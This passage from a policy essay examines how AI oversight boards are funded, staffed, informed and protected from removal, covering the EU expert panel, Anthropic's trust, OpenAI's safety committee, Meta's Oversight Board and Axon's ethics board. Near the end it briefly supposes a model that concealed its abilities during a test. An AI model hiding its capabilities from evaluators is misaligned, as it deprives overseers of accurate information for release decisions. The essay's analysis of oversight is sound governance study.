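Under these rules, experts are paid for answering the AI Office's questions but apparently not for preparing formal warnings on their own initiative. Attending the October meeting would also have been unpaid. The fees are probably small beside a professor's salary, so few experts would change their opinions to get more paid tasks. A more likely problem is that busy experts will drop the unpaid work first, including preparing warnings, which is the part of the job that depends least on the AI Office. The Commission could fix this by paying every member a flat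 yearly fee. Paying for each warning would be worse because it would reward members for issuing them.

Anthropic says its trustees take no share of its profits and receive payment "only for their time and service", but it gives no amount. The public summaries of the trust also leave out who sets the fee, which matters because a fixed fee can create dependence too. Suppose a professor earns $200,000 from her university and $15,000 from a board. Losing the board seat would cut her income by 7%. If she instead went half-time at the university and the board paid her $150,000, losing the seat would cut her income by 60%. The second arrangement gives the board far more of her time, but she should accept it only if nobody she oversees can end it or reduce her pay during her term. The US Constitution similarly forbids Congress to cut federal judges' pay while they are in office.

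Anthropic also said that Ben Bernanke would contribute to its economic research alongside his work as a trustee. The research should teach him a good deal about the company. But if Anthropic also pays him for it, part of his income will depend on how useful its managers find him.

OpenAI has announced no pay figure for the directors on its Safety and Security Committee. They sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which, as an American charity, must list each director's pay in its public annual tax return. Directors who also serve on the company's board may receive a second fee, perhaps partly in shares, as is common at American companies.

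### How Meta funds its Oversight Board

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, so it does not pay individual members directly. When the board announced Meta's second payment to the trust, it explained that Meta cannot take the money back and that the trustees can spend it only on the board's work.

| Year | Meta's contribution | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | To set up the trust |
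| 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | $30 million, or at least $30 million a year | Through 2027 |
| 2026 | $13 million | Through 2028 |

Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) reports that the money covers three years, or $50 million a year. Accounts of the 2024 payment differ. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a single contribution of $30 million, while CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* refers to at least $30 million a year for three years. Both could be right if the $30 million was the first of several instalments, but neither source says so.

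On 2 April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding sharply that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and the staff expected layoffs. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) noted that Meta had also handed more of its content moderation to AI and to users that year. Eight weeks after the Platformer report, Meta made its latest payment, of $13 million. Carozza, a co-chair of the board, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money secured the board's operations through 2028, but no public commitment covers 2029.

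The new money pays for one more year and equals about a quarter of the yearly rate agreed in 2022. The trust may have savings, so this amount is not necessarily the board's budget for 2028. Before an earlier round of cuts, Social Media Today predicted that the board would lose staff and be able to hear fewer cases.

Platformer links the cuts to Meta's need to save money for its AI data centres. There is no evidence that they were punishment for the board's sharp criticism in April 2025, when Meta dropped fact-checking in the United States. The board still comments publicly on Meta's conduct. On 20 October 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of an Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere. But a board loses the same staff whatever the company's reason for cutting its budget.

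The trust therefore protects the board from retaliation over a particular ruling, at least until the money runs out. An AI board that oversaw models for ten years might need new money three or four times, and each time the developer could set a lower figure. If the developer instead had to add a year's funding every year, so that the trust always held enough for three, the board could keep working for three years after the developer stopped paying. Compulsory fees would protect the board better. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees that the law makes its licensees pay, so a power company cannot withhold its share because it disliked a safety review.

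### Whose staff they are

Part-time members rely on staff to collect documents, check facts and draft reports. The EU panel's staff work for the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They check members for conflicts of interest, check that the panel follows its procedures and process requests from national authorities. This is efficient because the AI Office knows the developers and their models. But the panel is supposed to warn the AI Office about risks the office may have missed, and some staff helping to prepare a warning would report to the managers who had missed the risk.

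The EU has placed an expert panel secretariat outside the Commission before. Since March 2022, the European Medicines Agency has run the secretariat for the expert panels on medical devices, according to an amending decision by the European Commission. The agency does this on the Commission's behalf but has its own director and management board. The EU has no comparable agency for AI. Leaving the AI panel's secretariat to the Joint Research Centre alone would be a modest improvement, because the centre does not enforce the AI Act.

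Meta's Oversight Board has its own data team, which asks Meta for proof that it has carried out the board's recommendations. By August 2025 the team had found published evidence that Meta had fully implemented 60 of them and partly implemented 47. For another 47, Meta said it had acted or was already doing what the board wanted, but it had published no evidence. Without the team, the board would have had to rely on Meta's own account of all of them. An AI board that approved a model on conditions would need a similar check that the developer had met them before it approved the next model.

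The Oversight Board has also made its co-chairs managers of the company that runs its operations, so members now have a direct say in the budget. That should help them protect the work they value most, but it also takes up their time and makes them partly responsible for the cuts.

The staffing of Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee is harder to assess. When Richard Fontaine joined Anthropic's trust, he mentioned conversations with the trust's "team", which could mean employees or simply the other trustees. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, an OpenAI critic and general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, especially if it could hire staff. OpenAI does not appear to have said since whether the committee has hired any.

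### Access to models and documents

On paper, Anthropic's trustees have the widest right to information. The lawyers who drafted the trust's agreement with the company wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that trustees can request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. "Resources" could include staff, or computing time to test a model. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information. It may also refuse if the expense or effort would be clearly unreasonable and obviously greater than the benefit to the trust.

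The words "clearly" and "manifestly" favour the trustees, since a company could not refuse a request merely because it was inconvenient. A company could more easily use confidentiality as an excuse. Evidence that customers are misusing a model may consist largely of their private conversations with it, and the company could withhold all of these on legitimate privacy grounds. Having an independent specialist read the conversations and report to the trustees without naming customers would avoid this problem.

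The right is also not fully secure. As the lawyers described the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend its key agreements, presumably including the one on information, without the trustees' consent.

O'Brien reports that OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general gives Kolter "full observation rights" to attend all meetings of the company's board, on which he has no seat, and access to the information that board receives about AI safety decisions. An observer hears the directors argue before they decide, which minutes rarely convey. But he cannot vote, and he learns only what reaches the board. If managers resolve a disagreement over a test result among themselves, he may not hear about it, so his committee needs a separate way to reach the engineers who ran the test.

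Kolter is the only person the memorandum names apart from the attorney general. Over a long development programme, the right should belong to whoever chairs the committee, so that it does not lapse when Kolter leaves. Outsiders cannot tell how he has used the right. He declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

The EU panel can draw on the Commission's legal power to demand documents, but only if the AI Office approves the request. The expert leading a task must first show that she cannot do it without the documents and get authorisation from a third of the panel, which is 20 members when the panel is full. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, and can pause this period by asking for more detail. If it refuses, it must give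 reasons and report the refusal to the member states' representatives on the European Artificial Intelligence Board.

Only the task leader and her two contributors may see what the developer sends. If all three find the documents alarming and propose a formal warning, they need 31 votes, so at least 28 must come from colleagues who have not read the evidence and might reasonably hesitate. A secure reading room open to any member before a vote would reduce this problem, at some risk of leaks.

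According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, members can also test a model directly if the Commission appoints them to evaluate it. The Commission must then consider whether this compromises any task they are already doing for the panel. If so, someone else takes over that task. The panel could therefore be without the experts best able to test models when it discusses the results.

A developer can also weaken a board by sending it less work. Platformer's sources said that Meta's referrals had slowed. The Oversight Board can cope with this because users submit almost all its cases. Meta referred only eight of the 558,235 submitted in 2024. A board that reviews unreleased models can't rely on users for cases, so its rules need to state which models the developer must submit.

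### Whether better conditions keep members

No AI review board appears to have published a survey of its members or the results of exit interviews, so outsiders can't tell how much pay, staff or access to information affects retention. The closest evidence comes from the five people who have left Anthropic's trust. Three left to avoid a conflict of interest or take another post, and none of the five publicly blamed pay, staff or access to information. This is weak evidence, since people often keep their complaints private when they leave, but it suggests that competing careers affect retention more than pay does.

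Research on company boards offers better evidence on how pay affects members' effort than on whether it keeps them. Adams and Ferreira (2008) found in *Do Directors Perform for Pay?* that directors of American companies were less likely to have poor attendance when they were paid more per meeting, even though the fee averaged only about $1,000. The study did not randomly assign fees, so companies that pay more may differ in other ways that affect attendance. If the effect is real, the EU's decision to pay nothing for ordinary meetings may reduce attendance somewhat.

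The Commission's experience with its medical-device panels also suggests this. After several years, it concluded that it needed to change how it paid experts for work on guidance and standards, though it did not say that anyone had left because of the old terms.

Staff and access to information may matter more than pay to the people AI boards most want to keep. A specialist who could earn far more at a developer has presumably joined for the influence or the interest of the work, and she gets little of either if she spends her 14 free days chasing documents. A higher fee would not have kept the members of Axon's ethics board who resigned in 2022 because the company had gone against their advice. This account of members' motives is still a guess, but boards could easily test it by asking each departing member how many days the work took, which requests the company refused and what would have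 persuaded her to stay.

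## Resignation, removal and abolition

When a member of a review board resigns or is dismissed, a successor can fill the seat, whereas abolishing the board eliminates the seat itself. In practice the three overlap. An authority can effectively abolish a board by dismissing every member and appointing no replacements, and members sometimes resign because staff and investors have made it impossible to stay.

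### Resigning in protest

On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers, its electric stun weapons, to stop school shootings. A few weeks earlier, its AI ethics board had voted 8 to 4 against a much smaller plan, a police trial of such drones. Board members pleaded with the company not to announce the school plan, but it went ahead.

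By 6 June nine members had resigned and Axon had paused the project. Schuett and colleagues say the board had 11 members, although the earlier vote implies 12, so two or three people stayed. Only four members had supported the police trial, which means at least five of the nine who left had opposed it. Axon might have paused anyway because of the public outcry, but the resignations made it hard for Axon to claim that independent experts had approved the idea.

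Later that year Axon set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which has a narrower role than the nine had and comments on a limited number of products. The nine had helped to stop one product, but they had no say on the next one.

Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had chaired the panel, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the safety of the space shuttle. The shuttle Columbia broke apart the following February, killing its crew of seven. *The New York Times* then reported that NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members and two of its consultants before the accident, and that a sixth member, the retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, had resigned in protest. Some of those removed thought NASA wanted to silence them, but NASA said it had wanted new people.

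After the accident, investigators and members of Congress criticised the panel as ineffective, and in September 2003 all nine members resigned. Their resignation was more an admission that the panel had lost its authority than a protest against NASA. It left the agency's head, Sean O'Keefe, free to appoint new members, which he did by the end of the year under the retired vice-admiral Joseph Dyer, who led the panel until 2016. The new panel met and reported more often. In 2005 Congress required it to send its annual report to legislators as well as to NASA, and to check whether the agency had followed the accident investigators' recommendations.

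NASA had to rebuild the panel because the law still provided for it, whereas Axon could replace its board with something weaker. NASA was also lucky that the shuttles did not fly again until July 2005, which gave the new members more than a year to learn the work before NASA needed their opinion on a launch. An AI developer would be unlikely to stop releasing models while its board recovered.

Resignation works best as a warning when several members leave together over a specific decision that the company can still reverse, and publicly explain why. The Axon members met all of these conditions. Kauderer's resignation had much less effect, and most people learned of it only after the accident. A single resignation can still matter when it is part of a wider protest, as one was at Google in 2019.

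The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people most willing to leave an organisation are often those who would have complained most effectively if they had stayed. Suppose a board of five opposes a release by three votes to two. If one opponent resigns in protest, the remaining members are tied and the replacement has the deciding vote. If the company appoints the replacement, it can choose someone who supports the release.

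Confidentiality further weakens resignation as a form of protest. A member of the EU panel who left because the AI Office had ignored an alarming test result could announce her departure but might break the law by describing the result. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether she had left in protest or because she was too busy.

Under American securities law, if a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows of the disagreement, the company must normally disclose the disagreement within four business days and publish any letter the director wrote about it. That rule now covers the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects, but not the trustees. Anthropic could promise the same disclosure when a trustee resigns over a disagreement, with an exception for details that would help someone misuse a model.

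### Leaving for the company overseen

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust after about seven months to become the company's executive in charge of policy and government relations. When Anthropic announced his appointment as a trustee on 21 January 2026, he had already said publicly that he planned to step down as president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institution. He was well qualified for the executive job, having worked in three presidential administrations and co-led a California working group on advanced AI.

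No public evidence suggests that the prospect of the job influenced anything he did as a trustee. But Anthropic did not say in its announcement when the job talks began, or whether he recused himself from any of the trust's business during them. In April, while he was a trustee, the trust chose Vas Narasimhan as a director. Narasimhan now oversees a management team that includes the former trustee, who presumably helped choose him.

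Studies of other professions have found people favouring their future employers. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms they later joined. In both jobs, someone can please a future employer through many small judgements, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

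The prospect of a later job can also make officials stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined lawyers at the US securities regulator and found that those who left for private law firms had, on the whole, pursued cases more aggressively. Law firms apparently wanted people who had proved their skill. That incentive seems weaker for a trustee, because a developer hiring someone to manage its relations with governments wants good contacts and sound judgement, and is unlikely to seek out the trustee who was toughest on it.

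Rules for public officials address the problem in several ways.

| Who | What the rule restricts | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner in charge of a large US bank | Taking paid work from that bank | One year |
| Senior US officials | Lobbying their former agency for someone else | One year |
| British ministers | Lobbying the government | Two years |
| EU officials | Work connected with their last three years in office, which their institution can forbid or limit | Two years |
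| Anthropic's trustees | None known | – |

The rule for bank examiners fits a review board best. It restricts examiners from joining a bank they supervised but leaves them free to join any other. Congress passed it in 2004 after the official who had led the supervision of Riggs Bank took a job there. British ministers can often take a job in the industry they regulated as long as they do not lobby for it. That condition does little to stop them from using their office to earn a job offer. Britain also enforced its rules weakly, as the committee that advised on them could not punish anyone. The government abolished the committee in October 2025 and divided its work between two other bodies.

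The main objection to a cooling-off period is that it shrinks a pool of candidates that is already small. The effect should be modest for Anthropic's trust, since a one-year ban would close off only one employer and most trustees have had careers far from AI companies. If a quarter of 20 willing candidates refused to serve under the ban, 15 would remain for five seats. The same rule would shrink the EU panel's pool much more, because its members advise on every provider of general-purpose models. A young specialist in testing models would have to give up most of the private jobs in her field for a year after leaving a post that barely pays.

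The length of a ban on joining a developer after leaving the board should depend on how many employers the ban covers. A board that oversees one developer could bar departing members from joining that developer for a year or more. A public panel could instead require members to declare job talks with a company as soon as they begin and to withdraw from matters involving that company. It could then limit the ban to members who had recently led work on one of the company's models. A longer ban could come with pay, though that would make the board more expensive.

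Either rule would still let members join a rival eventually. Paul Christiano left Anthropic's trust in April 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board 29 months later, so even a two-year ban on working for any developer would not have delayed him. By then, most of what he had learned as a trustee about Anthropic's models was probably out of date.

Anthropic could adopt a cooling-off period without new legislation by promising not to employ trustees for a year after they leave. This would also make the company less tempted to recruit from a board that has often had barely enough members.

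### Dismissal at will and for cause

When a rule does not say how a member can be removed, American courts usually assume that whoever appoints an official can dismiss them at will. A member in this position can still give honest advice, but she may lose her seat for it. American statutes that allow removal only for cause usually specify "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which does not cover an unwelcome vote.

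*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* was for 90 years the main legal support for protecting members of federal agencies from dismissal. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, over policy differences. In 1935 the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid such dismissals. Humphrey had died the year before without regaining his seat, so the case concerned his unpaid salary.

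*Trump v. Slaughter* put that precedent in question. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without accusing her of misconduct. Lower courts ruled in her favour, and she returned to work twice, each time for a few days before a higher court intervened. On 22 September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the dismissal to stand while it considered whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. At the hearing that December, most justices seemed inclined to side with the president.

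The constitutional argument against Slaughter is that the president is responsible for all executive power and must therefore be able to dismiss those who exercise it. The same argument would obviously be made against a federal AI board that could block the release of a model. A board that only gave advice would have a better defence because it would exercise little power of its own. However, Congress has often given advisers no protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court indicated in May 2025 that the Federal Reserve might be a special case because of its unusual history and structure, which a new AI board could hardly claim to share.

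Anyone designing a federal board should plan for the possibility that a president might dismiss its members. The board's rules could set a quorum low enough for it to keep working after losing a few members, and could require the reasons for any dismissal to be published. American states have more freedom to protect board members, because the federal Constitution's limits on protecting officials from the president do not apply to a state's own officers. That protection would still depend on the state's constitution and courts.

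Slaughter's experience also shows that a legal victory may achieve little. Even if a court eventually finds a dismissal unlawful, the board may have approved several models in the meantime without the member who would have objected. An AI board could protect itself better by keeping a member in her seat until an independent person had found grounds to dismiss her, with immediate suspension only for serious security breaches.

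The EU panel has nothing like this. The Commission can dismiss an expert who breaks the confidentiality undertaking, and an expert who takes a job with an AI provider no longer meets the conditions for membership. Both grounds are reasonably clear, but the Commission's standard rules for its expert groups add a vaguer one, that a member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively". If applied to the panel, that wording could cover a member who never attended, but an official might also use it against one who kept reopening a question the AI Office considered settled.

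An expert could challenge her dismissal in the EU's courts, though her two-year term might end before they ruled. The Commission would rarely need to dismiss her and risk a lawsuit, because it can stop giving her tasks and decline to renew her term.

Stockholders of an ordinary Delaware company can remove directors with or without cause, but if the board has staggered terms, they need cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The staggered terms that Anthropic plans to use after its founders leave could therefore make some of its directors harder to remove as well as slower to replace.

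### OpenAI's directors in November 2023

No investor or employee had the legal power to remove OpenAI's directors in November 2023. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned from the company the same day.

The directors lost control within days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. One of the four directors, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also signed it. TIME points out that many employees owned valuable equity that the crisis could make worthless. Employees may also have sincerely believed that the board had made a mistake, especially since the directors gave them only a brief, vague explanation.

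Of the four directors who had removed Sam Altman, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI's board and Adam D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former technology executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. The departing directors formally resigned, but the people they oversaw had forced them out, and no rule requiring cause for removal could have prevented it.

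The directors' legal security still gave them bargaining power. Nobody could simply dismiss them, so Altman had to negotiate his return. He agreed to stay off the board at first and to accept an investigation into what had happened, and he rejoined in March 2024, after the investigation ended. Directors whom investors could have voted out would probably have obtained neither concession.

An AI board that may have to dismiss a chief executive or stop a major release should prepare for the reaction. It can write down its reasons in a form it can publish and choose someone who could run the company in the meantime. It can also ask how many employees stand to lose money and whether they could move to a rival together. OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss their chief executive but had persuaded hardly anyone that they were right.

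Anthropic's employees have a formal role in disputes over one designated board seat. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can object when the trust fills that seat or removes its director without cause. The employees then vote on the question. The trustees can remove the director for misconduct without this procedure.

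thezvi writes that employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity. That may favour people who care about more than their own wealth, although a generous employee may also want the shares to be worth as much as possible when she gives them away. An orderly vote is better than a threat to leave within a weekend. But it gives a decision about who oversees the company to people who work for that company.

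### Ending a board during an inquiry

The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major computer attacks and recommended how to prevent more of them. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members came from both government and industry. The board was advisory and had no power to compel evidence. In its third report, published in April 2024, it criticised Microsoft, one of the government's largest suppliers. It found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the company could have prevented an attack in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email.

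In late 2024 the board began examining how another group of Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members, in the same order that ended the department's AI board. The department gave the general reason that it wanted to avoid misusing resources. The dismissals stopped the inquiry, but the order is weak evidence that anyone intended this, since it covered every advisory committee in the department.

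The order did not abolish the board, and the department could have appointed new members the next day. It does not appear to have done so, and the board seems to have published nothing on the telephone hacks. Other agencies and committees of Congress continued their own investigations, but the government lost the joint account that officials and outside experts would have written for the companies that had to prevent the next attack.

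The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and was one of the models for the cyber board, has a firmer legal basis because Congress created it by statute. The statute did not prevent President Trump from dismissing its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. But the board still had enough members to act, as well as permanent staff and a budget from Congress, and it went on investigating accidents.

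Dismissing an AI board's members in the middle of a review could be worse than abolishing the board between reviews. The developer may already have given its test results and explained its safeguards to the dismissed members, who no longer have any authority to respond. New members would have to ask for the same information again, and the developer might have released the model by then.

### Who can change Anthropic's trust

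Changing the rules of Anthropic's trust can make its trustees powerless without dismissing them. Stockholders can amend the trust's key documents without the trustees' consent, a power that the lawyers who drafted the trust called a failsafe on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The majority required for an amendment was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

The failsafe has a reasonable purpose. Trustees choose their own successors, and five people could use their power foolishly or for their own ends. Without a way to overrule them, the company and its investors would have to rely on the courts. But a trust meant to resist commercial pressure is of limited use if investors can remove its powers whenever it resists them.

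*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by a blogger who obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware, reports the thresholds for changing the trust. From November 2024, one route required 85% of the voting power, and the alternative depended on stock held by the founders. The charter also required the approval of three-quarters of the directors. On a board of five that meant four votes, so at least two of the three directors elected by the trust would have had to agree. These requirements protected the trust's rights under the charter, but not necessarily the separate agreement that governs the trustees.

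Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that treats the stockholders' power as a kill switch, because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust. The paper nevertheless considers Anthropic a better model than OpenAI. The kill-switch description was fair at the time, but the prospectus Anthropic filed in October changes who could terminate the trust.

The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general votes, according to the cover of the Anthropic prospectus, so neither the founders nor everyone else combined can reach a supermajority of those votes alone. If the 85% threshold applied to all these votes together, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of everyone else's votes. At a 75% threshold, they would need about half. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that selling more ordinary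 shares would not dilute the founders' 50.1%.

The trust is therefore safer from investors than the critics feared, provided the founders support it. The danger, on thezvi's reading, is that the founders and employees could act together to overrule it. If he is right, the power to overrule the trust has moved from investors to the managers and staff whom it exists to check. Investors would have less reason to worry about this than members of the public who fear that the company will misjudge a dangerous model.

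The founders' protection of the trust also has two gaps. First, if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary voting shares, so outside investors could decide the result. Second, the special share lapses once enough founders have left. thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on, but any remaining power of stockholders to amend the trust would pass largely to investors at the time when the trust matters most.

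Since the company is listed, it would normally have to notify stockholders in a public filing before a vote to weaken the trust. This requirement gives trustees, employees and journalists time to object, but it does not protect the trustees from a private warning that such a vote might follow if they made trouble.

Ending the trust would not end Anthropic's public purpose. According to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), even if someone uncommitted to the mission gained control of the trust's stock, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Delaware law lets stockholders who own 2% of a listed public benefit corporation's shares, or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less, sue it for failing to balance profit against that purpose. This threshold is far easier to meet than the 10% threshold for enforcing the trust.

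Winning such a case would be much harder. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites experts who think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly. A judge can ask whether directors considered the public interest, but will rarely overrule their judgment about an unreleased model. Trustees with the power to choose directors can choose different ones without having to prove anything in court.

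### Four kinds of protection

A board's legal basis determines who can end it and how much effort that takes.

| Protection | Who can remove it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Nasa's panel kept its nine seats after every member resigned |
| Company charter | Stockholders and directors, by the required majorities | Anthropic's trust, so far untested |
| Contract or settlement | The parties, by agreement | OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general |
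| Publicity | Nobody, but it has no legal force | Axon paused its armed drones and replaced its board |

A statute is the strongest protection for a board's existence, but it protects the board's members less well, as the dismissals at the FTC and the transport board show. A president can also leave seats empty without any change to the law. The Cyber Safety Review Board was established only by executive order, which the next president could have revoked without Congress.

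A charter can protect a company's board from a change of managers, but it protects the board from the company's owners only as far as the voting thresholds allow. A settlement with a public authority has the important advantage of involving someone outside the company, but the two sides can renegotiate it in private. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement because it was making a stock-market listing difficult. Requiring the two sides to publish any proposed change and invite comments before agreeing to it would make it harder to weaken a settlement unnoticed.

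Publicity is the fastest of the four and the only one members can use on their own. It worked at Axon because anyone could understand the danger of an armed drone in a school. A disagreement over whether a model had concealed its abilities during a test would be much harder to explain in a resignation letter, especially if the evidence were confidential.

An inexpensive rule suitable for almost any AI board would keep members in office until they finish any review already under way, subject to a deadline and to removal for serious misconduct. With such a rule, the cyber board might have completed its work on the telephone hacks before its members left. The rule would have to be in a statute or in a charter that is hard to amend, because a president or a company that wanted to stop a review could otherwise cancel the rule first.
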